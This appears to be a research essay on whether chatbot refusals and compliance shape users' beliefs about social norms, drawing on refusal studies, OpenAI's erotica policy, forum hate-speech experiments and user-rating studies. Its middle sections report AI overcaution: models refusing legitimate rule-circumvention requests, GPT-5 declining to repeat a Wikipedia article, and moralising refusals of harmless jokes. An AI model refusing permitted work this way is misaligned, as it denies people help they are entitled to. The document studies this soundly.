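The refusal taxonomy *You Shouldn't Have Asked* deals more closely with contested content. Its test set had 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories, about two thirds from a safety benchmark and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. Sixteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese Qwen family responded to every prompt. They complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in another 4%. Models thus usually refuse requests of this kind, but someone who makes several will probably get at least partial compliance with one.

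The pooled figure doesn't show whether the models complied with the same prompts. A user moving between the sixteen models would find a stable boundary if they had all complied with the same fifth of the prompts, but the boundary would seem arbitrary if each had complied with a different fifth. The set also mixed new models with much older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, so the figure doesn't describe what a typical user encountered in 2026.

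In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested how ten AI systems respond to hateful beliefs. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes the work. The researchers held 180 conversations in which the user expressed antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant beliefs, and judged whether each of the 1,800 replies challenged, reinforced or intensified those beliefs. About one in thirty replies from mainstream systems was high-risk. That is an average of one for every three ten-reply conversations, though a few conversations may have contained most of the high-risk replies.

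Such replies became more likely as conversations went on, and dedicated AI companions, which simulate a friend or partner, did worse than general assistants. The mainstream systems tended to reinforce conspiracy theories without encouraging violence. This matters for norms because agreeing with a user's prejudice is closer to stating approval than writing ten jokes on request. Someone who asks one question may also come away with a different idea of what a chatbot accepts than someone who talks to it for an hour.

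### Rules on erotica and OpenAI's change of course

Written rules could give users a steadier signal than individual replies, but OpenAI has changed its rules on sexual content and has not always followed them. Its first Model Spec, from May 2024, barred models from producing material unsuitable for a professional setting, which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* reported that the company was also considering whether to allow such material in age-appropriate contexts, but had ruled out deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people).

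The next major version appeared on 12 February 2025. In OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company stressed "intellectual freedom" and said that it would keep guardrails against real harm. This version sorted content into three classes:

- Prohibited content, which a model should never produce, covered only sexual content involving minors.
- Restricted content included dangerous information and sensitive personal data. A model could still transform such material if the user supplied it, for example by translating it.
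- Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, was acceptable in appropriate contexts.

On paper, adult erotica had gone from something models should not produce to something they could produce depending on context. The same did not happen with slurs and hatred, since Dai and colleagues list hate speech among the things OpenAI's policies prohibited later in 2025.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an "adult mode" in which ChatGPT would write erotica for adults who had verified their age. TechSpot reported that Altman denied this would turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. Users at first expected the mode in December, but the target later moved to the first quarter of 2026. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on the company's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT, when asked about the mode, had said it would never allow explicit content.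 Chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' plans, even though they are the source most users have in front of them.

OpenAI then postponed the mode. A spokesperson said other work was a higher priority for more users and that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In late March 2026, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the critics feared a sexual chatbot would encourage unhealthy attachment and expose minors to sexual content. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment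 before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

The company has since tightened the limits for younger users. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for everyone it identifies as under 18. This version avoids romantic language (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*) and restricts explicit sexual content more tightly than the adult version does (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Little had changed for adults by September 2026. Adult mode had no launch date, and ChatGPT still applied its existing restrictions to requests for erotica (Crítica, 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*).

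xAI's chatbot Grok, by contrast, has looser guardrails and a "Spicy" mode. In January 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X after people used Grok to make sexual deepfakes of real people. The Wall Street Journal found in 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children, The Independent reported. In Britain, the ability to generate pornography can determine whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot. Ofcom explains that a chatbot can fall outside the Act if it deals with one user at a time, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornographic content.

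Users who know only one of these products may see a fairly clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable content. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Grok finds the boundary in a different place, although the public's views are the same. The obvious explanation is company policy, so either model's behaviour is weaker evidence of what other people find acceptable.

The announcement of adult mode and the retreat from it were public, so they may have affected perceived norms more than any private reply. The announcement implied that many adults wanted erotica from a mainstream chatbot, while the retreat showed that people close to the company objected. Readers could have taken either as better evidence of what others accept.

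### How many people meet such content

Ofcom's latest survey covered 2,004 British children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17, and adds that 64% of adults used chatbots and that 35% of child users did so daily.

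Most of this use is unrelated to contested content. Among the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. If both percentages apply to ages 8 to 17, about 7% of children online use a chatbot for company. The survey asked why children used chatbots, so these figures don't show how many encountered sexual or hateful material. Ofcom published the survey alongside *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions that treats the way a relationship with a chatbot develops over time as a possible risk, even where no single message is harmful.

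In Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), one in ten UK respondents aged 18 to 24 reported an intimate or sexual interaction with an AI companion. Four in five had interacted with a companion of some kind, which suggests that the survey defined the term broadly. Individual services can still have large audiences. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) puts the audience of one service, run by Novi, at nearly 6.5 million people a month worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom is investigating the service over its age checks.

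Only a minority of young British adults therefore seems to have used sexual chatbots, though such use is not rare. If private use alone shifts a norm, it will probably do so first in groups where that use is concentrated. Any effect on everyone else would have to come through news, gossip and users' posts.

### What refusals convey

Refusals could also change perceived norms by making some conduct seem more widely condemned than it is. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' refusals to help people break rules depend on whether those rules deserve to be followed.

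The researchers drew on political philosophy to list the reasons why a rule might not deserve compliance. The body that made it may have no authority, the rule may be unjust or absurd, someone may be applying it unfairly, or the person may have a good reason for an exception. An AI model wrote 1,290 requests for help getting around rules, including control cases in which the rule was fair. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords, schools and families. In one case, a journalist working under an authoritarian government wanted to get around censorship.

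Pattison and colleagues discarded requests that gave a model some separate reason to decline, such as a plan involving forgery, and requests in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. They sent the rest to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model judged whether each answer gave usable help, without being told which system had written it.

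The models declined 75.4% of the requests in which the rule did not deserve compliance. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason against the rule but still declined. One model gave a journalist practical advice, while another refused.

The result makes refusals weaker evidence of public opinion. If a model refuses about as often whether people support a rule or think it absurd, users can infer almost nothing about people's views from a refusal, unlike in the earlier worked example. A tenant who is refused help getting around a landlord's ridiculous rule would be wrong to conclude that most people side with the landlord. If many tenants made this mistake, it would produce pluralistic ignorance.

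The requests were synthetic, however, and AI judges did most of the sorting, so the 75.4% doesn't estimate how often real users meet such refusals. They also concerned rule-breaking, and models may refuse more selectively when asked for jokes or fiction. Earlier work that Pattison and colleagues cite suggests a more general problem. Across 32 models, those that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A refusal from a strict model may therefore reflect general caution, so a user can't tell from one refusal whether the content was especially objectionable.

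The wording of refusals can still make them read as moral judgments. Most of the sixteen models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* justified their refusals mainly by saying the request was wrong or harmful, and less often by citing company rules. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites Zappavigna (2026) for the point that moralising refusals explicitly present the user's request as improper or unacceptable, and warns that such refusals may leave users feeling shamed or provoked.

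Models can also refuse harmless requests in moral terms. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-5 to repeat Wikipedia's article on ethnic stereotypes, it declined because the text contained derogatory stereotypes about protected groups, and it offered a neutral summary. A sociology student could reasonably take this to mean that decent people don't quote such material, even to study it. The group-chat student, who wanted the slurs for a laugh, would get the same lesson, but it would be more justified in that case.

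### Whether looser norms would be a loss

Some people would welcome it if permissive models loosened norms about content. The forum post *OpenAI’s NSFW policy* objects that chatbots treat human sexuality as if it were limited to the basic facts of reproduction, and notes that people were already sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring its warnings. Erotica that adults write or read for themselves is legal in most places. It may embarrass people mainly because they wrongly think others disapprove, and a permissive chatbot might help correct that mistake.

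Strict moderation removes some speech that few people would call harmful. Dai and colleagues point to mothers who protested when platforms removed pictures of breastfeeding, and to members of marginalised groups who reported that platforms took down their posts about hate speech but left the hate speech up. A novelist writing believable dialogue for a racist character would likewise benefit from a model that can tell depicting racism from endorsing it.

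These arguments are much weaker when the content shows a real person who hasn't agreed to it. In 2023 the UK Safer Internet Centre said schools had begun to report that children were using AI image generators to make, or try to make, indecent images of other children. A pupil shown in such an image gains nothing if other people feel less ashamed of sexual content. Classmates help protect the pupil by refusing to share the image and expecting one another to refuse. Weakening that expectation would do harm even if nobody's private opinion had changed.

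Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether people distinguish the two kinds of content. OpenAI did in 2024, when it considered allowing erotica but ruled out deepfakes, but users might not. If they notice only that a chatbot now produces sexual material, their tolerance of erotica could spread to sexual images of classmates. A model that wrote erotica but firmly refused to undress a real person might make the difference clearer, by showing that the objection is to the lack of consent, not to sex. A researcher could test this by showing people one kind of model or the other, then asking how acceptable they find each kind of content and how acceptable they think others find it.

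Hateful jokes are harder to sort into acceptable and unacceptable, since a joke about an ethnic group has no single target who could consent to it. Friends who belong to the group may joke with a slur among themselves without offence, while the same joke from someone else may drive a member out of the chat. People who put free expression first may accept such departures for the sake of looser taboos, but the members who leave had no say in that choice.

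Wrongly refusing erotica also does less lasting harm than wrongly allowing faked pictures of real people. An adult who can't get erotica from ChatGPT can find it elsewhere within minutes, and OpenAI could relax its rules later, but a pupil can't get a faked picture back once it has gone round the school.

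## Experiments on exposure to what other people say

Researchers can control which comments people see far more easily than what a chatbot writes. Several have done so with hateful comments and unpopular political views. Their experiments bear on the second and third links of the chain, in which people form a belief about others and then act on it, but participants based that belief on what other people said rather than on a model's output.

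### Deleting hateful comments or answering them

In *Normative change and culture of hate*, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018) built an online forum and varied the existing comments that participants saw there. They recruited 180 residents of Germany through a website for small paid jobs and gave each a neutral username and avatar. Each participant had to comment in nine threads, each under a picture about feminism, LGBT rights, refugees or poverty. Participants saw only comments that the researchers had selected from a pilot session, not one another's.

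Each participant saw one of four versions of the forum, assigned at random:

- Baseline: each thread had two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments.
- Censored: the hostile comments were missing, and nothing indicated that anyone had removed them.
- Friendly only: the neutral comments were missing too.
- Counter-speech: the hostile comments remained, but other users had replied with objections such as "this is a prejudiced judgment".

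Three raters, who didn't know which version a participant had seen, scored the 1,469 usable comments from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile).

| Version | Participants | Average hostility | Comments scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47 | 4.63 | 24 |
| Censored | 46 | 0.39 lower | 4 |
| Friendly only | 42 | 0.40 lower | 15 |
| Counter-speech | 45 | 0.14 lower (not significant) | 18 |

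The drop of 0.39 is modest, about a third of a standard deviation. But the average understates the change at the hostile end of the scale, where the number of comments fell from 24 to 4. The raters also marked comments that contained slurs, insults, threats or negative stereotypes. The estimated probability of such a comment was 16% in the baseline forum and 6% in the censored one, although the raters agreed much less on this measure.

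Removing the neutral comments as well did not lower average hostility further. One participant wrote seven of the 15 very hostile comments in the friendly-only forum, so they are weak evidence that seeing only friendly comments provokes people. Across all four versions, only 33 of the 180 participants wrote anything that scored 7 or more.

The weak result for counter-speech is more surprising, because participants could see plainly from the objections that others disapproved. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter conclude that people in online conversations follow what others do more than what others approve of, which agrees with what Bicchieri and Xiao found in the dictator game. But the margin of error for counter-speech is wide enough to include a reduction as large as the one from deletion, so the experiment doesn't show that objecting is useless. It also recorded only what participants wrote,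 so the change in belief is an inference, as it was in the garage litter experiment.

### After two terrorist attacks

In *The breakdown of antiracist norms*, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2020) used two attacks that happened during their study to separate the effect of norms from the effect of attitudes. They had already collected comments from 139 people in their forum when a 17-year-old attacked passengers with an axe on a train near Würzburg on 18 July 2016. Six days later, a man injured several people and killed himself with a bomb in Ansbach. After the attacks, they collected comments from another 135 people.

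They reasoned that, because participants were assigned at random, any effect of the attacks on attitudes to refugees should be equal in every version of the forum, so any difference between versions after the attacks must come from the comments on display. Hostility towards refugees rose by 0.56 points on the nine-point scale in the forum with some hostile comments, hardly changed in the one with only neutral and friendly comments, and fell slightly in the one with only very positive comments. In the first forum, the increase was largest among the most hostile comments, at about one point.

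The design doesn't depend on knowing how far the attacks changed attitudes, which helps because *Hostility on Twitter in the Aftermath of Terror Attacks* (2024) describes the evidence on that as mixed. The rise of 0.56 is unlikely to be chance (P = 0.004), but the argument rests on the difference between the versions, where the P values are 0.11 for the neutral and friendly comments and 0.054 for the very positive ones. The result is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is not conclusive.

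The 2018 and 2020 papers also seem to share participants. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter ran the 2018 experiment on 4 and 5 August 2016, less than two weeks after the Ansbach bombing. Without the counter-speech group, it had exactly 135 participants. If these are the same people, the second paper is not an independent replication of the first. It also qualifies the first, because the versions of the forum differed significantly in hostility towards refugees only after the attacks. Deleting hateful comments may therefore matter most when people are unsure what is acceptable.

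*The Spreading of Hostility* (Álvarez Benjumea, 2019) suggests that a shocking event makes people doubt whether the old norm still applies, so they pay closer attention to what others do. The thesis cites earlier experiments in which hearing just one person condemn or condone racism swayed the next participants, and people conformed more to another person's opinion when the norm was less clear. Norms about AI content are new, and many people may be similarly unsure of them.

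*Uncovering hidden opinions* (Álvarez-Benjumea, 2022), a later forum experiment, varied how many xenophobic comments participants could see while discussing immigration. The more they saw, the more hateful their own comments were. The effect came mainly from people who were already likely to oppose immigration. Álvarez-Benjumea calls this an "emboldening effect", in which prejudiced people keep quiet when nobody else is being offensive and speak up when somebody is. On this account, the hateful comments made some people more willing to express their views but did not change anyone's views.

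### A donation in Pittsburgh

People can be emboldened only if they have views they normally hide, and surveys suggest that many do. In *Immigration, identity, and anonymity* (2022), Irish residents overstated their support for Black and Polish immigration when asked directly rather than anonymously. *Party affiliation and support for Muslim newcomers* (2020) found that intolerance in Norway was also more widespread than people openly admitted.

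Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether learning about other people's opinions can lead people to express such views openly. Between August and October 2018, they surveyed 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh metropolitan area. Each participant first read three facts about local history and politics. For half of them, one fact was that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, and for the rest, it was that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county. Both were true because the county is only part of the metropolitan area, but they gave very different impressions of the participants' neighbours.

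The researchers then offered to donate to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants to reduce legal and illegal immigration. To make the group's position clear, they quoted its founder's view that European-American society needs a European-American majority to survive. The donation would cost participants nothing, and anyone who authorised it would receive an extra dollar, so refusing meant giving up money.

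Finally, the researchers told everyone that the results would appear on a website open to the other participants from the area. They told half that the site would show only percentages, and the other half that it would show individual decisions. The wording for the second group also hinted that names might appear, though the site never identified anyone.

| | Donated in private | Donated in public |
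|---|---|---|
| Read that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Read that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

The prospect of an audience cut donations by a third among participants who had read about Clinton's win, but made no significant difference among those who had read about Trump's. Private donation rates were almost identical in the two groups, so the news of Trump's win didn't make participants more hostile to immigration, at least not straight away, but it did make people who were already willing to donate more willing to be seen doing it.

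Bursztyn and colleagues explain this with a model in which people care about both the act and their image. Take someone who opposes immigration and gets a benefit V from donating. In public, this person also wants each onlooker to think that the two of them agree, and h is the weight they give to this. Suppose that a share P of the onlookers oppose immigration and that everyone else acts on their real views. Donating then brings V + hP, because it pleases the onlookers who oppose immigration. Declining brings h(1 − P), because it pleases the others. The person declines if

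V < h(1 − 2P)

In private there are no onlookers, so h is effectively zero and the person donates regardless of P. News about the neighbours changes P, so it can affect public behaviour without changing private behaviour.

A small change in P may be enough to change a person's decision. Participants who read about Clinton's win estimated on average that 42.6% of Pittsburgh voters agreed with anti-immigrant statements, while those who read about Trump's win estimated 50.1%. With the invented values V = 0.1 and h = 1, a person would decline to donate at the lower estimate, where the right-hand side is 0.148, but would donate at the higher one, where it is just below zero.

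In the model, tolerant people can also feel pressure to donate in public to fit in with a hostile majority. In Pittsburgh, the Trump message removed the stigma of donating but did not noticeably create this pressure, since the public donation rate after the message was only two points above the private one.

The researchers asked participants about their neighbours' views only after the donation, so people who had just donated may have exaggerated how many others agreed with them. The main experiment also can't show whether the Trump message removed a stigma or the Clinton message created one. A smaller experiment that the same researchers ran around the 2016 election supports the first explanation. Before the vote, people donated less when they expected a surveyor to see their decision, but this gap disappeared in the week after Trump's victory.

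Another possible explanation is that Trump's win made greed seem more acceptable, so participants took the dollar more openly. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran another experiment that left Trump out and directly varied how popular anti-Muslim views seemed. The pattern was similar, so greed is an unlikely explanation.

### How onlookers judge someone who breaks the norm

A norm depends on onlookers as well as on the people who might break it. In November 2018, Bursztyn and colleagues recruited 1,830 self-identified Democrats and asked each to split $2 with a participant from the first experiment. The Democrats knew this person had authorised the anti-immigrant donation, but not that the researchers had paid a dollar for it. They also learned whether the donor had expected the decision to be public, and whether Trump or Clinton had won the donor's area.

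The Democrats gave an average of $0.78 to private donors from either kind of area, $0.81 to public donors from a Clinton area, and $0.88 to public donors from a Trump area. The difference was clearer in the share who gave nothing, which was 8% for public donors from a Trump area and between 18% and 22% for the other three groups.

Bursztyn and colleagues argue that the Democrats were inferring donors' motives. Someone who donates in private, or in public among neighbours who would disapprove, presumably means it. But a public donor surrounded by Trump voters may only be trying to fit in, so the donation is weaker evidence of what they really think. The amounts fit this explanation, although the comparison between the two groups of public donors falls just short of significance (P = 0.051). The comparison of those who gave nothing provides much stronger evidence.

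This result matters for the last link of the chain. People become more willing to express a forbidden view once it seems popular, and even onlookers who probably dislike the view punish them less for expressing it. The first few people to break the norm therefore make it easier for others to follow. If the view only seems popular, this process could spread a false belief about what the group thinks (pluralistic ignorance).

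### Getting used to hate speech

Neither the forum nor the Pittsburgh experiment found that people's private views had changed, but both lasted only minutes. Bursztyn and colleagues expect that views might change later, as people hear more hostility and some are persuaded or conform. Psychologists in Warsaw propose that views could change in a different way, through desensitisation to hate speech.

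*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) combined two nationwide surveys in Poland with a laboratory experiment. In the first survey, 1,007 adults rated how offensive they found six examples of verbal abuse. According to The Journalist's Resource, the respondents also said how often they encountered hate speech and whether they would accept a member of the targeted minorities as a neighbour, co-worker or family member. People who encountered hate speech more often found it less offensive, and people who found it less offensive were more prejudiced.

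The second survey asked 682 people aged 16 to 18 about refugees. According to International Business Times' *Exposure to hate speech could make you more prejudiced, study finds*, those who came across more hate speech against refugees were more prejudiced against them and more supportive of radical anti-immigrant policies. Surveys like these can't establish causation. Prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common, and someone who agrees with an insult is unlikely to find it very offensive.

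In a laboratory experiment by Soral and colleagues, 75 students read five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to judge their design. The researchers varied whether the pages contained hate speech. Soral and colleagues argue that exposure increases prejudice. But *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of such research, records the experiment as showing a decrease in the intention to discriminate, of 0.47 standard deviations (d = −0.47). The two papers would contradict each other in this way if high scores on a scale meant acceptance in one and rejection in the other, but nothing confirms that this is the cause. Until someone checks the data, the experiment is poor support for either side.

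The review pooled results from 55 studies published up to December 2021. Across eight experiments, exposure to hate made attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative, with d = 0.41. That effect would be meaningful and larger than the one from deleting comments in the German forum, but the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.82, and the experiments differ so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from −1.05 to 1.88. Many of the experiments used political propaganda or news reports, which are meant to persuade in a way that a stray comment isn't.

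The outcome most relevant to desensitisation is aversion, a negative emotional reaction to the hateful content, and Madriaza and colleagues found no clear effect on it. The two experiments give d = 0.03, with an interval wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. The three surveys give d = −0.32, with an interval from −1.02 to 0.37, which includes both a large loss of aversion and a modest increase. The review therefore neither confirms nor rules out the Warsaw account.

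A brain-imaging study from the same research group suggests that exposure to hate speech weakens the brain's response to other people's pain. The study had few participants, and they were young and similar in politics and education, as PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study reveals hate speech dulls brain's empathy responses* (2023) points out.

Exposure to hate speech can also make people less accepting of it. In the survey experiment *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, respondents who had just read examples of hate speech were less likely to agree that people should be free to express deeply offensive opinions. In the German sample, the share who supported an anti-Muslim statement fell by about five percentage points. The setting may matter, since a survey about regulating hate speech may remind people why they object to it, while people who see it in an ordinary thread may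 conclude that nobody else objects.

Exposure may also change how normal hate speech seems. For *Media of Contempt* (2020), Soral, Liu and Bilewicz surveyed 1,060 adults about their main sources of information and questioned 628 of them again six months later. Frequent social media users saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than people who relied on traditional media did, and were more prejudiced against Islam. Perceived normality statistically explained part of the link between social media use and prejudice. But the researchers measured perceived normality and prejudice only in the second round, so the prejudice may have come first.

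### From people's comments to a model's output

Participants in the German forum saw evidence that somebody had written hateful comments, and those in Pittsburgh learned how their neighbours had voted. The commenters and voters belonged to the participants' own society, and the Pittsburgh voters lived in the same area as the likely audience. A chatbot doesn't belong to any such group, and its output responds to the user's own request, whereas the comments were already in the forum when participants arrived. If a student asks for ten slur jokes and gets them, the number doesn't show how often people tell such jokes.

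This difference largely disappears once someone posts the jokes. Forum participants knew the earlier commenters only by a username and a few lines of text. If a chatbot had written the hostile comments, participants would have read the same words and probably reacted the same way. The forum results therefore apply fairly directly to AI content that people post as their own, and to bots that pass for people. They apply much less to content labeled as AI-generated, which none of these participants saw.

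The forum results also suggest how a model's refusals might affect norms. A refusal resembles counter-speech to the student who asks for the jokes, because it's an objection, but it resembles deletion to everyone else in the group chat, who never see the jokes and don't know that anything is missing. Deletion had the clearer effect in the forum, so a refusing model may support the norm more by keeping content out of sight than by objecting to the request. Larger trials of content filtering have tested removal on real platforms.

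The Pittsburgh results imply that private requests are a poor measure of norm change. If a permissive model changed only what users thought others accept, users would request the same content in private as before but post more of it in public. Most of the new posts should come from people who already wanted to make them, like the participants whom hateful comments emboldened.

The Pittsburgh experiment also gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that when participants' estimate of the share of their neighbours with anti-immigrant views rose by one percentage point, the public donation rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. In the earlier worked example, the very permissive model raised a user's estimate of how many peers accept some content from 40% to 41%. At the same rate, about two more people in a hundred would post the content openly. The rate may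 not apply, because it comes from a political question on which participants thought their neighbours were almost evenly divided, and near an even split a small change in belief can reverse which side seems to be the majority.

Onlookers in the experiment with the Democrats were lenient when a donor might only have been fitting in, which raises a possibility more specific to AI. If everyone in the group chat knows that chatbots freely write slur jokes, posting one may seem to reveal less about the student, who can say that the chatbot wrote it and that everyone does it. But the student still chose to ask for the joke and to post it, and friends may hold both choices against them.

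Desensitisation would carry over most easily to AI outputs, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the words. But the evidence that reading hate speech reduces people's aversion to it is much weaker than the evidence that people adjust what they say in public to what they think others accept.

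## Experiments on how a chatbot's refusal or compliance changes users' judgments

Participants in the forum and Pittsburgh experiments were reacting to other people. In a few other experiments, users judged a chatbot's reply. These experiments come closest to testing the second link of the chain, but nearly all of them measure users' opinions of the chatbot rather than their beliefs about what other people accept.

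### Five replies to the same request

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the US through a website for paid studies. Each participant used four chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. They made two requests to each chatbot, one with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive, both assigned by the researchers. They rated every reply on seven-point scales, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings.

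The requests were worded harmlessly, so only the motive made them benign or malicious. In one, the participant asked for classic jokes, either to collect them in a light-hearted coffee-table book (benign) or to rework them to offend particular groups (malicious). Another request was "How do vaccines work?"

GPT-4o had written five replies to each request in advance:

- Direct refusal: the chatbot declines and gives no reason.
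- Explained refusal: it declines and says why.
- Redirection: it declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance: it seems cooperative but gives only general information.
- Full compliance: it answers the request completely.

Some participants got full compliance whenever their motive was benign and one of the other four replies whenever it was malicious. For the rest, it was the other way round.

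For one question, participants rated how ethically appropriate the reply was. The type of reply explained 21.9% of the variation in their ratings (η² = 0.219), while the motive explained only 0.04% (η² = 0.0004). Zheng and colleagues conclude that "what models do strongly shapes what users believe models should do".

The figure for motive makes participants look more indifferent than they were. The regression results in the paper imply roughly these average ratings of ethical appropriateness, out of seven:

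| Reply | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Ratings of direct refusals were about a point higher when the motive was malicious, while ratings of full compliance were about a third of a point lower. This is the pattern we would expect if people think chatbots should refuse malicious requests. These differences cancel out when averaged over all the replies, leaving almost no overall effect of motive. Zheng and colleagues also measured whether the reply suited the motive. This explained 1.3% of the variation in ratings, about thirty times as much as motive alone but far less than the type of reply.

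The main result therefore holds. Participants rated full compliance highest even when they were supposed to have a malicious motive, and well above any open refusal.

### What the ratings measure

These ratings don't show that the chatbot's behaviour changed people's standards, because participants were rating a particular reply. Someone can rate a reply highly because the chatbot complied without changing their view of what chatbots ought to do. To detect a change in standards, the researchers would have had to ask about the same kind of request before and after the reply, or about a new request that the chatbot hadn't answered yet. The researchers did ask separately how far the chatbot should have complied, but the 21.9% figure doesn't come from that question.

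The harmless wording may also explain the high ratings more simply. Only the participant knew the motive, so a chatbot that explains how vaccines work to someone secretly planning an anti-vaccine speech has done nothing obviously wrong. The researchers had also checked that no reply contained harmful content. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people approve when a chatbot writes slurs or fakes a sexual image of a classmate.

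Participants role-played the malicious motives, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stayed in character. Those who did may have reported what a malicious person would think of the reply. In the question, the researchers told participants to consider their assigned motive and to weigh how well the reply balanced being helpful with avoiding harm. This made helpfulness part of the ethics rating, so an unhelpful reply was bound to score lower.

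Annoyance may have lowered the ethical ratings of refusals further, but it can't explain them entirely. On average, direct refusals scored about 2.1 for satisfaction and 3.6 for ethical appropriateness, so participants distinguished between a reply they disliked and one they thought unethical. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* provides similar evidence that satisfaction is a poor guide to what people believe. In that study, 599 Americans rated an AI's answers to 18 factual questions. They could tell to some extent that false answers were less accurate than true ones, but they were still more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal.

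Each exchange in *Let Them Down Easy!* consisted of one request and one reply, but real users can object, rephrase or explain themselves. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about refusals, argues for treating a refusal as part of a continuing conversation. A student who gets the slur jokes only on the third attempt has learned that the chatbot has a limit and that asking again can get past it, which a single exchange could not show.

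Partial compliance raises a different problem for the hypothesis. It is the kind of refusal users mind least, but they may also learn the least from it about what is off limits. Participants liked it much better than open refusal and rated it only 1.3 points less compliant than full compliance, compared with 4.2 points for a direct refusal. But it contains no statement that the chatbot is holding anything back. If the student asked for slur jokes and got some mild jokes about national habits, they might not realise that they had reached a limit.

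### How users vote on refusals

Votes on Chatbot Arena avoid the problem of role-play, because users make their own requests. They see answers from two models and either vote for the better answer or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single request. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest with 88% accuracy. The program distinguished ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as having no access to current gold prices.

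| Type of answer | Share of votes won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Users thus judged ethical refusals more harshly than technical ones, although neither gave them what they wanted. The gap remained when Pasch controlled for the competing models and the length of their answers. He suggests that users find ethical refusals moralising or patronising. The results are consistent with this, but nobody asked the voters for their reasons.

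About 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to requests that OpenAI's moderation filter didn't flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. These refusals won 7% of votes, compared with 11% for refusals of flagged requests. Pasch concludes that users accept refusals more readily when the request is clearly harmful. But the other model was probably also more likely to refuse a flagged request, so some refusals of flagged requests may have won only because they were compared with another refusal.

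The results for particular kinds of content are even less certain. Ethical refusals won 17% of votes when the request was hateful and 5% when it was sexual, but there were only about 40 requests of each kind, so these percentages represent roughly seven wins and two. This is weak evidence that users saw more reason to refuse hateful requests than sexual ones. The figures for sexual and violent requests are also identical in every column, which may be a copying error, since there were 42 sexual requests and 234 violent ones.

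More fundamentally, a vote shows what one user wanted from a private request. The student who asked for ten slur jokes would probably vote for the model that wrote them, even if they thought posting one would be wrong. The voters are also self-selected, and the people the jokes insult have no say unless they happen to vote.

If developers trained models to win votes like these, the models would become more compliant because users preferred compliance. A user who knew this could still take a permissive model as evidence that many people want such answers. But when Zheng and colleagues tested reward models, which score answers during training, some ranked direct refusal highest for requests with malicious motives, so training doesn't simply pass on what users prefer.

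### Whether users notice that a model is selective

The earlier worked example assumed that people learn more from compliance when they know the model sometimes refuses. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* roughly tests this kind of reasoning, though for accuracy instead of norms. For one group of participants, the AI answered all 18 questions. For the other groups, it declined two or four. If it declined when its confidence was low, its remaining answers should have seemed more trustworthy.

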